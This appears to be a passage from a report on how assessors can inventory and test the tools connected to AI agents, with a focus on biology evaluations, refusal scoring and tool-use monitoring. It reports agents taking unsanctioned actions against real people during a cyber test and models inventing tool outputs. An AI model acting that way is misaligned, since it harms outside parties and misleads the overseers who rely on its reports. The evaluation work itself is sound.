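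AI systems are writing many of the new tools. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He found them in the first month of work on 28% of servers, which held 36% of the tools. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with such traces. The true share is probably higher, since copying code from a chat window leaves no trace. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged that 85 had AI-written READMEs, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85 projects. The two methods measure different things, though, because a programmer may write the code and have a chatbot write the README.

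This means a shortage of programmers no longer limits how many tools an inventory has to cover. It could also make public surveys less useful, because an agent that writes a tool for one job and then deletes it never publishes it. Stein says his method will stop being useful if agents come to build their own tools as they need them.

### The trial with payment tools

The study includes one test of whether such a survey can help a regulator. Stein tracked tools that let agents spend money, as part of a trial with UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. The model scored each server 0 if it had no payment function, 1 if it only showed payment information, 2 if it created a payment request, 3 if it paid through a company such as a card processor, and 4 if it moved money directly, as with cryptocurrency. Human checkers agreed with the model 83% of the time.

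The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found a trend towards cryptocurrency tools, which worry regulators because the payments are hard to reverse. Neither finding measured how much money agents had moved. The findings were intended to let the authorities know early which firms to interview and which usage records to request.

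Public tools can be an early sign of the connections AI companies will build into their own products. A programmer published an unofficial server for Google's calendar in December 2024. Anthropic built a calendar connection into its product four months later, and OpenAI did so four months after that. An assessor could likewise watch the servers that hobbyists and researchers publish to anticipate what agents will soon be able to reach in a laboratory.

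### Carrying the method over to biology and chemistry

Stein's survey classified 8,989 tools, 5% of the total, under scientific research and technical analysis. These tools received about 1% of tool downloads. A separate analysis, which grouped servers by the wording of their descriptions, found a chemistry and biology cluster within this domain, along with clusters for mathematics and weather. The survey did not assess CBRN risk, and the paper does not report how many tools in the chemistry and biology cluster could contribute to harm.

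The science domain is also broader than its name suggests. One of Stein's two examples is a server for Ghidra, a program that security researchers use to reverse-engineer software, so the 8,989 figure is not a count of laboratory science tools.

The payment trial is a better model because it applied a specific question to every server. A version for chemistry and biology could sort tools into the classes already described, from scientific databases to ordering channels. NIST's scheme already has a category for physical tools that covers laboratory equipment. The grades described in the previous section would have to replace the occupational measure of stakes, which reflects how much a professional's decisions usually matter at work. That has little to do with what somebody could do by misusing the same tool.

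The search would also need more sources. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes several registries that Stein did not use, some of which store servers while others only link to them. Scientific tools also have their own hubs. *SCP* (2025), which presents a system for connecting scientific agents, lists its servers by field, and a GitHub search could miss tools that exist only there. *Building AI-Ready Data Systems for Space Life Sciences* (2026) mentions BioContextAI, which gathers biomedical MCP servers, and proposes a machine-readable registry of databases to help agents find the right one. If research fields adopt such registries, assessors could read them too.

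One rule in Stein's payment test would need to change. In an example given to the model, a server with almost no documentation was assumed not to handle payments. That assumption is fine for counting a trend, but a search for hazardous tools that relied on it would miss any server whose description is too short or misleading. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that both companies and individuals can publish MCP servers, and that the quality of their descriptions may vary greatly. An unclear description should therefore lead to a review.

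### Searching for a rare kind of tool

Even a very good classifier performs poorly when almost nothing it examines is relevant. Suppose that 200 of the 177,436 tools matter for chemical or biological risk, a number invented here because nobody has published a real one. Suppose also that the classifier has 95% sensitivity, so it catches 95 of every 100 relevant tools, and 99% specificity, so it clears 99 of every 100 irrelevant ones.

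It finds 190 of the 200 relevant tools and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 177,236 irrelevant tools, or about 1,770. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 1,960 tools on the assessor's list are therefore relevant, so somebody has to review the list before anyone publishes or acts on it.

The review is tedious but feasible. It would take one person about 163 hours, or four weeks, at five minutes a tool. After that, only new tools need checking. Stein's collection grew by an average of about 13,000 tools a month, and growth at that rate would produce around 130 false alarms each month.

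Those figures assume 99% specificity, which is generous. At 90%, there would be about 17,700 false alarms, and a single reviewer would need most of a year. The agreement rates in Stein's study, between 72% and 83% for most labels, came from different questions and do not measure specificity, but they are a reason to test a new classifier on tools experts have already labelled before trusting it.

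Searching only the 8,989 science tools would reduce the false alarms to fewer than 90 if all 200 relevant tools were among them, but the sorting into domains is unreliable. If a quarter of the relevant tools were sorted into other domains, the search would find about 140 instead of 190, and the results would not show that any were missing. A second language model could shorten the list instead, but it would rely on the same poor descriptions as the first and probably make some of the same mistakes. A specialist should make the final decision by looking at what the tool does.

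### What the inventories leave out

Download counts don't measure how often agents call a server's tools. A download shows that somebody installed the server, perhaps to try it once, and a company that sets up a fresh computer for every job may install the same server hundreds of times. The counts also leave out copies that companies store internally, servers that run remotely, and ready-made connectors inside a chatbot, so data like Stein's would miss most use of the life-science connectors described above. Only logs of calls can show what agents did with a tool.

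Stein's data don't include private servers. The detergent company's notebook function will never appear on GitHub, and neither will a drug company's internal tools, which may be more capable than anything public. Stein calls his results a lower bound for this reason. He also recorded each server only once, in October 2025 for older servers and February 2026 for the rest, so his data don't show tools added later.

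The hardest gap to close in both inventories is that a browser or a code tool can reach databases that no entry names. General tools made up only 14% of the tools in Stein's survey but 45% of the downloads, so much of what agents can reach is covered only by entries as vague as "web" or "computer". A company could remove every biology connector from its register and still have an agent that looks up protein sequences through a browser. Stein warns that tool tracking will become less informative if the shift towards general tools continues, and suggests also tracking published skills, which describe the specific jobs people want these tools to do.

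Assessors can partly account for code execution by registering the network addresses that the code may contact. If the list allows only 12 sites, the assessor can examine all 12. Claude Science's list of permitted addresses could serve this purpose if someone checks it whenever a user adds to it. For an open browser, the assessor can record only that the agent reaches the public web, and should then treat every public database as connected, even if the register names none of them.

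## Testing a model with and without a tool

In the detergent company's register, two of the three connections had no valid test. To test a connection, an assessor runs the same model on the same tasks with and without it, then compares the scores. But adding a tool also gives the model extra attempts and extra text, and sometimes causes extra refusals, any of which can change the score.

### The basic comparison

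Suppose the company wants to know how much its enzyme-design tool helps the agent. The chemists have records of several hundred past projects, each with unpublished measurements of how well different versions of an enzyme survived hot water. Each task gives the agent one enzyme and a list of its versions, and the agent succeeds if it picks one of the 10% that survived best. The assessor runs every task in four arms, which differ only in what the agent can reach.

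| Arm | What the agent can reach | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nothing outside the model | Shows what the model can do alone |
| Search | Web and literature search | Shows what published text adds |
| Specialist tool | Search and the enzyme designer | Shows what the designer adds to search |
| Irrelevant tool | Search and a program that returns a protein's weight | Shows how much of the gain comes from extra attempts |

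The assessor has to disconnect the laboratory notebook first, because it holds the answers. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND. They removed the data tables from the paper and software files given to one set of agents, so those agents had to run the program to get the numbers. In the part of the study on choosing a suitable tool, every agent had web search, so the results cannot show what search contributed.

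Separate runs of the same agent can start from different ideas, which adds noise to the comparison. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents choose changes to proteins, avoided this by making the conditions with and without tools stages of a single attempt. The agent answered before it could call any tool, answered again after one round of tool results, and could then keep revising its answer, with up to four rounds in all.

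One problem with this design is that the instructions for the first answer already listed the tools, so the no-tool stage was not quite free of them. Another is that in 372 of the 861 attempts that reached the one-round answer, the agent had not yet requested a tool, although it had seen a preview of what the tools would return. That stage therefore measured the effect of offering tools, which is smaller than the effect of using them if the tools help. Counting only the attempts with tool calls would be worse, though, because agents may call tools mainly on the tasks they find hard.

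### Choosing harmless tasks

The best stand-in for a dangerous task is a "safe proxy", the term used in NIST's draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The tester makes the task less dangerous without changing the capabilities needed to succeed. If that is impossible, the guide suggests testing the model on single steps of the dangerous process, or on tasks that experts think need similar skills.

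The enzyme task only requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous task. It can show that the designer makes the agent better at choosing protein changes, but someone with biosecurity expertise would have to judge how far that improvement carries over to dangerous tasks. NIST advises testers to write down such assumptions and to use several comparable tasks, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single task.

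The difficulty of the tasks also matters. If the agent already succeeds 95% of the time without the designer, the designer can barely raise that rate, so it will wrongly appear to add nothing. The assessor should try out a few tasks first and keep the kind that the unaided agent sometimes gets right.

### Agents, people and baselines

Testing an agent on its own is inexpensive and can be repeated hundreds of times, but it doesn't show what a person would achieve with the agent's help. Measuring that requires what NIST calls an uplift study, in which people attempt the task with and without AI. NIST argues that this is sometimes the only direct measure, because people and AI systems often share a task in ways that make their contributions impossible to separate neatly.

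Isolating the effect of a tool requires giving both groups the same model and only one group the tool. A group with only internet access is a useful baseline for judging the model and tool together.

NIST's advice on running these studies is mostly about keeping the groups comparable. Participants should have about as much expertise as the malicious actors being studied, and a skills test on the first day is better than asking them to rate themselves. They also need practice with the model, and the groups must not share information. NIST suggests looking closely at the best performers as well as the average, since a tool that greatly helps one participant in twenty could still be a serious concern.

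An expert baseline shows whether an agent has reached a professional standard, but not which part of the system was responsible. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience as the baseline for *ABC-Bench*, a set of DNA-design and laboratory-automation tasks for agents. They allowed the biologists five hours and 200 dollars per task, and no AI.

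Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline may be too low. They set each task as a programming problem, and several participants made coding errors. A biologist would often use a ready-made design program or work by hand instead. NIST recommends giving experts all the relevant tools and not telling graders who produced each answer.

### Safeguards and effort

The assessor also has to decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary user would get, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got past them.

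In July 2026, Anthropic reported on tests of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. A "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, performed well below the necessary level. The finished model refused, but its refusal alone would not have shown whether it was capable of running a campaign.

Most customers cannot get a helpful-only version of a model, so the detergent company would have to test with safeguards on. It should record this in its register, next to the date and the model.

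A model's reasoning effort can change its score as much as a tool does. Wang and colleagues set effort to low wherever they could, to save time and keep the runs under control, while Liu and colleagues set it to the maximum. The maximum is usually better for a safety test because a malicious user would have good reason to choose it. A low setting is more defensible for comparing runs with and without a tool, but a tool that seems useless at low effort may be valuable when the agent has more time to interpret the output.

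In any setting, assessors need to put the same effort into each arm. If they spend a week refining the instructions for the enzyme designer and ten minutes on the no-tool arm, the difference in scores will mostly reflect that week of work. It also helps to include a few easy tasks that the agent can solve only by calling the tool. If the agent fails those, the connection is probably broken, and a low score on the main test would be meaningless.

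### Counting denials

Lee and colleagues call an unanswered request a denial whether the model refused it or an outside filter blocked it, because the user gets no answer either way. Harmless stand-ins reduce denials but do not eliminate them. In ABC-Bench, three Claude models refused more than half of their attempts at one of the more ordinary tasks, designing DNA fragments that fit together.

Studies differ in how they score refusals. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the average and flagged any score for which the model had refused at least half of the attempts. Wang and colleagues published two sets of scores, one that left refusals out and one that scored each refusal as zero. On their scale, zero is the average of all the protein changes that laboratories had measured.

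How refusals are scored can reverse a model's ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in 87 of its 90 attempts in DRYLAB-Bench. Its final score was the highest of the 15 models when refusals were left out, which left only three attempts to score, and the lowest when refusals were scored as zero.

Denials can also make a tool appear to help when it doesn't. An agent with tools takes more steps, and a filter may stop it at any of them. For example, an agent might succeed on 36 of 100 tasks in each arm, with 10 denials in the no-tool arm and 40 in the tool arm. If the assessor counts denials as failures, both arms score 36% and the tool shows no benefit. If the assessor excludes them, the scores are 36 out of 90 (40%) without the tool and 36 out of 60 (60%) with it, so the tool appears to add 20 percentage points.

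An assessor can reasonably count refusals as failures or leave them out. Counting them as failures estimates what a user gets from the system with its safeguards. Leaving them out is meant to estimate what the model can do when it answers, but the estimate will be too high if the model refuses harder tasks more often. The assessor should publish both figures with the number of refusals in each arm, and should also compare the arms on only the tasks the model answered in both.

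A late denial needs separate treatment because if a filter stops the agent at its ninth step, the user may already have the results of the first eight. Liu and colleagues class a partial answer as a refusal if the agent cites safety concerns, which is reasonable for a capability score but could hide useful help given before the refusal. An assessor can have someone grade what the user had received by then.

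### Extra attempts and the irrelevant tool

An agent with a tool usually gets more chances to revise its answer than an agent without one. It proposes an answer, reads the tool's output, reasons again and revises. Some of the improvement might come from the extra reasoning, so the agent might have improved even if the tool's output had been useless.

The simplest control gives the agent the same number of rounds and no tool. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the average score across models barely rose. But the changes for individual models ranged from a fall of 1.19 to a rise of 0.61 standard deviations of the measured protein changes, and only 811 of the 1,350 attempts gave a usable answer. They concluded that this control was too noisy to rule out an effect of extra rounds.

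An irrelevant tool is a closer match to the real one. In the enzyme test, the agent in the control arm can call a program that returns the weight of each protein version. The program has similar instructions to the enzyme designer, takes the same input and returns a number, but weight is almost useless for predicting whether a protein will survive hot water. Suppose the agent succeeds on 36% of tasks with search alone, 41% with the irrelevant tool and 48% with the enzyme designer. Of the designer's 12-point gain over search alone, 5 points probably come from the extra rounds and only 7 from the designer's output.

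A user of the connected agent gets all 12 points, but if the company removed the designer and left the agent free to keep revising, it should expect the score to fall by only about 7.

A stricter control keeps the real tool but shuffles its results, so that each protein version receives the value for a different one. Wang and colleagues say they would run this control first, but they have not run it. They also point out that an agent might notice that the values make no sense and ignore them, in which case the test would partly measure how suspicious the agent is. Without such a control, their study shows that the whole procedure raised scores, but not how much of the rise came from the tools' results.

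The agents described 57.5% of the tool results as supporting their proposal and 42% as counting against it. This is indirect evidence that they read the results, but it doesn't show that reading them led to better choices.

A further arm would replace the language model with a simple script that picks whatever the tool scores highest. Wang and colleagues decided against this because it would study a different system. It would still be worth running for someone monitoring connections, because if the script does as well as the agent, the risk comes mostly from the tool itself.

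### How many tasks the test needs

To tell a real rise from 36% to 48% apart from luck, the assessor needs more tasks than most people would guess. The usual formula for the number of independent tasks in each arm is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ is 0.36, *p*₂ is 0.48, and *p̄* is their average, 0.42. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The numerator is 3.803 and the denominator is 0.0144, so the assessor needs 265 tasks per arm, or 530 in total.

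That calculation assumes different tasks in each arm. Running the same tasks in both arms usually reduces the number needed, because some tasks are easier than others and pairing removes that source of noise. Only tasks that the agent gets right in one arm and wrong in the other provide evidence about which arm is better, and they are usually analysed with McNemar's test. In each row below, the tool raises success by the same 12 points.

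| Success only with the tool | Success only without it | Tasks needed, each run in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of tasks | 4% of tasks | About 110 |
| 21% of tasks | 9% of tasks | About 160 |
| 31% of tasks | 19% of tasks | About 270 |

In the last row, success in one arm has no relation to success in the other, so pairing gives no extra precision. Even then the assessor has to write only about 270 tasks instead of 530. A short pilot will show which row is closest to the truth.

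Repeating a task gives a steadier score on that task but much less information about other tasks, so it is a poor substitute for adding a new task. Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of their three tasks, which come in up to ten variations. Wang and colleagues used 30 scenarios in three versions that differed only in their headings. If an arm has 27 tasks run ten times each, and the correlation between repeats of the same task is 0.5, its 270 runs carry about as much information as single runs of 49 independent tasks.

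Small tests are especially misleading when they find no effect. Suppose the company runs 50 tasks with and without the tool, and the model succeeds on seven only with the tool and on another seven only without it. The measured effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 15. NIST says an uplift study should be large enough to rule out an effect that would cause concern, and this test could not rule out the 12-point rise the assessor was looking for.

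In a trial where each person does one task, the 265 are people. Pairing is also harder, because someone who has solved a task can't attempt it afresh with a different tool.

### Tool settings in developers' own tests

Developers test their models for chemical and biological risks before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. NIST suggests that developers state which tools the model had, any limits on using them and how many runs they did. According to Lee and colleagues, developers have often not described in detail how they tested models with biological tools.

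ABC-Bench is easier to check because its standard set-up is public. Liu and colleagues report that its tasks appear in system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three tasks come with programming tools, two also have web search, and one includes a simulator for a laboratory robot. Each model has one published score per task, measured with the tools on. A developer who follows the same procedure can therefore measure how well a model performs with tools, but not how much the tools contributed.

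A system card may also compare one model with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons and concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond Anthropic's most capable model. That helps a customer decide whether to switch models. A customer about to connect a new tool needs scores for one model with and without that tool, and a developer can't produce those for every program its customers might connect. The detergent company would have to run the test itself or pay somebody to do it.

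### Keeping the test safe

A test can itself create dangerous knowledge, as GovAI warned about red-teaming. Wang and colleagues gave their agents hazardous goals instead of harmless stand-ins, and they plan to restrict the most severe prompts to verified researchers and AI developers. Even when the tasks are harmless, the results can show which tool helped most, so the assessor should store them as carefully as the private list of high-grade tools.

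The agent may also act outside the test. In July 2026, agents with live internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full capabilities. A chemistry or biology tester would want internet access and disabled filters for the same reason.

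AISI already used tighter network controls in its other evaluations. It now requires a specific justification for giving any tested agent internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also plans extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution, because some agents had wrongly concluded that theirs had none.

For most chemical and biological tests, the assessor can copy the relevant part of a database and let the agent query the copy instead of a live connection. Every arm of the test then gets the same records, another team can repeat the test a year later, and nobody outside learns what the testers were searching for. However, the agent can find only what the assessor thought to copy, so an agent that would have found an unexpected source on the live web will score too low.

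Existing measurements can sometimes replace laboratory work. DRYLAB-Bench scores proposals against 187,695 measurements that other researchers had published, so nobody has to make the proposed proteins. On average, 83.9% of the final proposals matched a measurement, and the benchmark used a computer estimate to score the rest. But the measurements cover only single changes to a protein, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent could combine several.

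Testing a model with ordering channels or laboratory links requires dummy versions that accept requests, return plausible replies and do nothing else. NIST suggests sandboxed copies of commercial services, including DNA suppliers, and simulated laboratories when physical experiments would cost too much.

A simulator can make an agent look worse than it is. In ABC-Bench, agents write a script for a laboratory robot, and a simulator checks it. Liu and colleagues also tried scripts from one OpenAI model on a real robot, using a supplier's standard kit. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in the simulator. They suspect this was because a person in the laboratory kept sending error messages back to the model until the script ran, while agents in the simulator did not always check their own work. A simulator can also make an agent look better than it is, since it may leave out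 problems such as blocked pipettes and contaminated samples.

The detergent company could run all its enzyme tasks on copied data and then repeat perhaps 30 of them on the live public database, with read-only access and a short list of permitted addresses. If the agent does much better on the live database, the copy is missing something useful, and the assessor should not rely on the test on copied data until someone finds out what it is.

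## What tool access has been found to add

Six recent studies help show what biological tools add, but only DRYLAB-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, scored the same models before and after they used specialist tools. The other five tested how well agents choose and run tools, how agents compare with experts, or how much a language model helps a novice.

Three of the six studies are new here. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) took agents through a protein-design project one step at a time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices chatbots to help with biology problems on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory.

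| Study | Who did the tasks | What they could use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRYLAB-Bench | 15 models | Six specialist biological tools | The same models before using the tools |
| RAND's study | 7 models | Web search, or the code of a specialist tool | None |
| ABLE | 15 models, of which 7 refused everything | Web search and ready-installed design tools | 11 experts, on three of the nine tasks |
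| ABC-Bench | 8 models | Programming software, web search and a robot simulator | Experts without AI |
| Novice study on computers | 57 novices | Chatbots and a web-research assistant | Novices with internet only |
| Laboratory trial | 153 novices | Language models | Novices with internet only |

The first four studies tested agents with tools, and the two studies of people mainly tested chatbots. All six are about biology. The GPT-4 chemistry agents that Chan and colleagues describe date from 2023 and are now outdated. The figures below should not be applied to AI systems connected to chemistry tools, which would involve different software and different physical work.

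### The same models before and after tools

For each of DRYLAB-Bench's 30 tasks, a model proposed three changes to a protein. Wang and colleagues scored them in standard deviations above or below the average measured change. The six tools gave indirect evidence about each proposal, but none returned the measured result.

The average score was 0.359 before the models used any tools, 0.407 after one round with tools and 0.475 after up to four rounds. Thirteen of the 15 models had higher scores at the end than at the start.

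The total rise of 0.116 is modest. If the measurements followed a bell curve, this rise would move a typical proposal from about the 64th percentile of measured changes to the 68th. The share of proposals in the top tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choice would put 10% of them there, so the models already had most of their advantage over chance without tools.

Some of the rise also rests on very little data. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.467, more than any other model, on the three attempts it did not refuse. Every model had equal weight in the average, so those three attempts counted as much as all of another model's attempts, which numbered up to 90. The average rise for the other 14 models is about 0.09. If refusals count as zero, the average for all 15 rises by 0.068, from 0.249 to 0.317.

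The paper's most dramatic example also needs to be read with care. On one task, GPT-5.6 Terra's proposals outranked 11.7% of the measured changes before it had tools and 98.9% afterwards. But the paper covers 450 combinations of model and task, with at most three attempts at each, so the results are noisy, and the most extreme one would look dramatic even if tools usually did very little.

Weaker models seemed to gain more. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 0.276 to 0.483, while Claude Opus 5 started at 0.378 and gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues think the models were converging on a limit set by the information the tools provide. If so, a cheap model with a good tool could do nearly as well as an expensive one, and assessors should test a connection even when the model behind it is weak.

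The pattern could also be partly an artefact. The gain is the final score minus the first, so a model that was unlucky at the first stage will appear to gain more. The correlation between first score and gain was −0.42, and with only 15 models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

In one task, the tools did not measure the property that mattered, which gives some indication of how much their information contributed. One tool's scores were strongly negatively correlated with the laboratory results, another's were almost unrelated to them, and a third tool was unavailable. Seven of the eleven models that answered still finished with higher scores, although two of those barely improved. Their average rise was about 0.22, nearly twice the rise across the whole benchmark. This suggests that models gain something just from reconsidering their answers.

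I would not rely on that too heavily. One task is a small sample, and a tool whose scores run opposite to the truth is still informative to a model that learns to interpret them in reverse.

The noisy control without tools also suggests the opposite, with an average rise of only 0.012. Two models lost about 0.2 on the mismatched task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in uninformative results.

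The models also drew on published knowledge. On the 16 tasks where many models proposed the same change, those popular changes scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for changes that only one or two models proposed. After the models used tools, answers with mostly popular changes scored 0.57 and answers with unusual ones scored 0.60. Tools may matter most where the literature offers no ready answer, but the benchmark did not test this.

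### Choosing a tool and running it

An agent has to pick a suitable tool and get it to work before the tool can help. Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could pick suitable tools, using 32 questions that described a function and 29 that described a realistic project. The agents either chose from a list of 53 tools or named one themselves.

Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the function questions when they had the list, and all seven did slightly worse without it. On the project questions, many scored between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the project questions may have been harder.

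Cai and colleagues found much the same in ABLE. Of the eight models that attempted the work, six scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on choosing a design tool, and the other two lost marks mainly by stopping early. The Frontier Model Forum listed not knowing which program to use as one barrier, and most current models can probably remove it for a user who describes the function clearly.

Agents were less reliable at running tools. Lee and colleagues gave agents the code for two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priority, and set them simple demonstration tasks. Each agent made ten attempts with each version of the instructions. Many agents succeeded often, but few succeeded every time, and a single mistake in handling data often caused the failure.

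Some agents did not run the tool at all. Grok 4.3 often gave up on the tool and wrote some simple code instead when it found that its computer had no graphics processor, although the instructions said that it didn't need one. In ABLE, every model except Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes invented a tool's output. An assessor therefore has to check the record of tool calls before concluding that a tool adds nothing.

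A person could correct many of these failures. Lee and colleagues think a diligent user who asked follow-up questions would probably get better results, even without knowing the tool. ABLE gives some support for this, since two models could usually run a design tool when they didn't abandon the run early. When Cai and colleagues excluded the abandoned runs, the average score for running the tool rose from 0.29 to 0.97 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 0.48 to 0.96 for Kimi K2.

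Adding biological knowledge to the instructions did not consistently help agents. Lee and colleagues added detail in stages to imitate users with increasing expertise. Agents did better with more detail when the task involved a harmless fluorescent protein, but worse when it involved a more complicated one, possibly because the detail drew their attention to one source of data and away from another that held the complete sequence. An expert's instructions may therefore be no better than a novice's if they don't address the point where the agent goes wrong.

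Small failures add up over a long project. ABLE split its project into eight practical steps, and Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on every step. It was perfect every time on four steps, and on the others it succeeded in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of runs. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the rates to estimate success on the whole project:

$$1^4 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

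That is fewer than three complete successes in 100 attempts. The estimate could be too low, because a useful result may not need a perfect score at every step. It could also be too high, because the tools were already installed and each step began with the correct answers to the earlier ones. An agent working alone would carry its mistakes into later steps.

The estimate is also out of date. The two best performers, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are both 2025 models. Seven models, including the newest ones tested from OpenAI and Anthropic, refused everything, so ABLE did not measure how well they could have done the work.

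### Agents compared with experts

Liu and colleagues report that all the agents in ABC-Bench beat the median expert. Four of the eight models always or almost always refused the third task, so the last column averages only the four that could be scored on all three tasks.

| Task | Experts' average | Range for models with a score | Average for the same four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that fit together | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
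| Write a script for a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Solve a design problem with no published method | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.55 |

The agents did worst on the problem that needed new reasoning. The last column shows that refusals by the other models do not explain the drop. The experts found that problem no harder than the robot script, so the agents' lead over the experts was smaller there. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than about nine in ten experts on the first two tasks but higher than only about half on the third.

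Published instructions exist for the first two tasks, and the agents had software suited to both. Tools may therefore help most when somebody has already written down the method, but this remains untested because ABC-Bench had no arm without tools. The experts' scores were also probably too low, for the reasons Liu and colleagues gave.

ABLE's experts did much better, perhaps because more than half of them had used similar tools before. They averaged 0.86 on running a design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.76. Those with hands-on experience scored 0.94 and the rest 0.72. But the experts did worse than both models on interpreting a tool's results, averaging 0.70 compared with the models' 0.90 and 0.92.

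The widest gap was in planning, where the experts averaged 0.55 and the best models about 0.9. This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the experts had one hour and another language model graded the plans for completeness, which rewards long, exhaustive answers. The models were also much weaker on the finer details of the plan than on its main steps.

Cai and colleagues conclude that agents could fill gaps in people's expertise, especially in planning and interpretation. That is plausible, but nobody in the study worked with an agent. They recommend testing people on the same tasks with and without a language model.

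### Novices with chatbots

Zhang and colleagues did test people, but with chatbots rather than specialist tools. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding problems. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Everyone could search the internet, but only one group could use language models, mostly from the first half of 2025.

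Language models raised accuracy a little over threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large effect. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices using models scored 0.253. The novices often failed to get the best answer out of the models, or did not recognise it. An agent that carries out the work itself might avoid some of these failures, so a chatbot study could understate what a novice would achieve with an agent.

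The study also used the DNA-fragment task from ABC-Bench. Novices with language models scored 0.778 and those without scored 0.167, while experts in Liu and colleagues' study had averaged 0.33. The two studies recruited and tested people differently, so the scores don't prove that novices with chatbots beat experts. The novices' results do show how a chatbot can help someone use software it isn't connected to, because the person can run the code.

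On one task, novices with language models did no better than those without, scoring 0.534 against 0.582. Both groups received the main scientific paper they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it would have been the models' main contribution. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

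The study has other limits. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. The written results come from only ten people, each of whom answered many questions. These limits are unlikely to explain a threefold rise, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Computer work and physical work

Almost all the results so far are answers or files on a computer, and nobody made the proteins that agents designed in RAND's study or ABLE. Some of the designs in RAND's study had a predicted shape close to the original protein's, but Lee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the designs would work.

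The laboratory trial is the best evidence here on whether language models help novices with physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with language models completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with internet only. The organisers preregistered their plan and had the results judged independently. They describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer.

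Even so, 153 people is a small sample when so few succeed. The percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The trial suggests that language models of that period were unlikely to raise laboratory performance by 12 points, the rise Zhang and colleagues found for work on computers, but it does not show that the models were useless in a laboratory. Although the two studies used different tasks and different people, their contrasting results fit NIST's earlier point about physical work.

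The trial tested neither specialist tools nor connections to laboratory equipment, and the models it used are now more than a year old. A connected robot could matter more than better advice, because it takes over some of the hands-on work. All three of ABC-Bench's robot runs succeeded, which is encouraging for ordinary research, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. A person also set up the equipment and told the model where each ingredient was. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have since let a model direct experiments in an automated laboratory.

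There is good evidence that agents can choose and run biological tools for computer work, but more limited evidence, mostly from DRYLAB-Bench, about how much the tools add. None of the six studies compared people or agents doing physical work with and without a connection to laboratory equipment. So the detergent company could not use these studies to estimate what its cloud laboratory link adds, even if it had a perfect test of the enzyme designer.

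## Watching how connected tools are used

The detergent company can't yet measure what its cloud laboratory link adds, but it can record what the agent does with the link and have someone review the record. A developer such as OpenAI has to do the same for millions of users, nearly all of them harmless, and the job is difficult mainly because there are so many.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose one of the company's chemists asks the agent to summarise what is known about enzymes that remove egg stains in cold water. The agent makes five tool calls, and the software around it records each one.

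| Tool and input | What came back | Permission used | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper index: enzymes, egg stains, cold water | 35 abstracts | Read | None needed |
| Protein database: one enzyme from the papers | Its sequence and structure | Read | None needed |
| Laboratory notebook: results for similar enzymes | 6 experiment records | Read | None needed |
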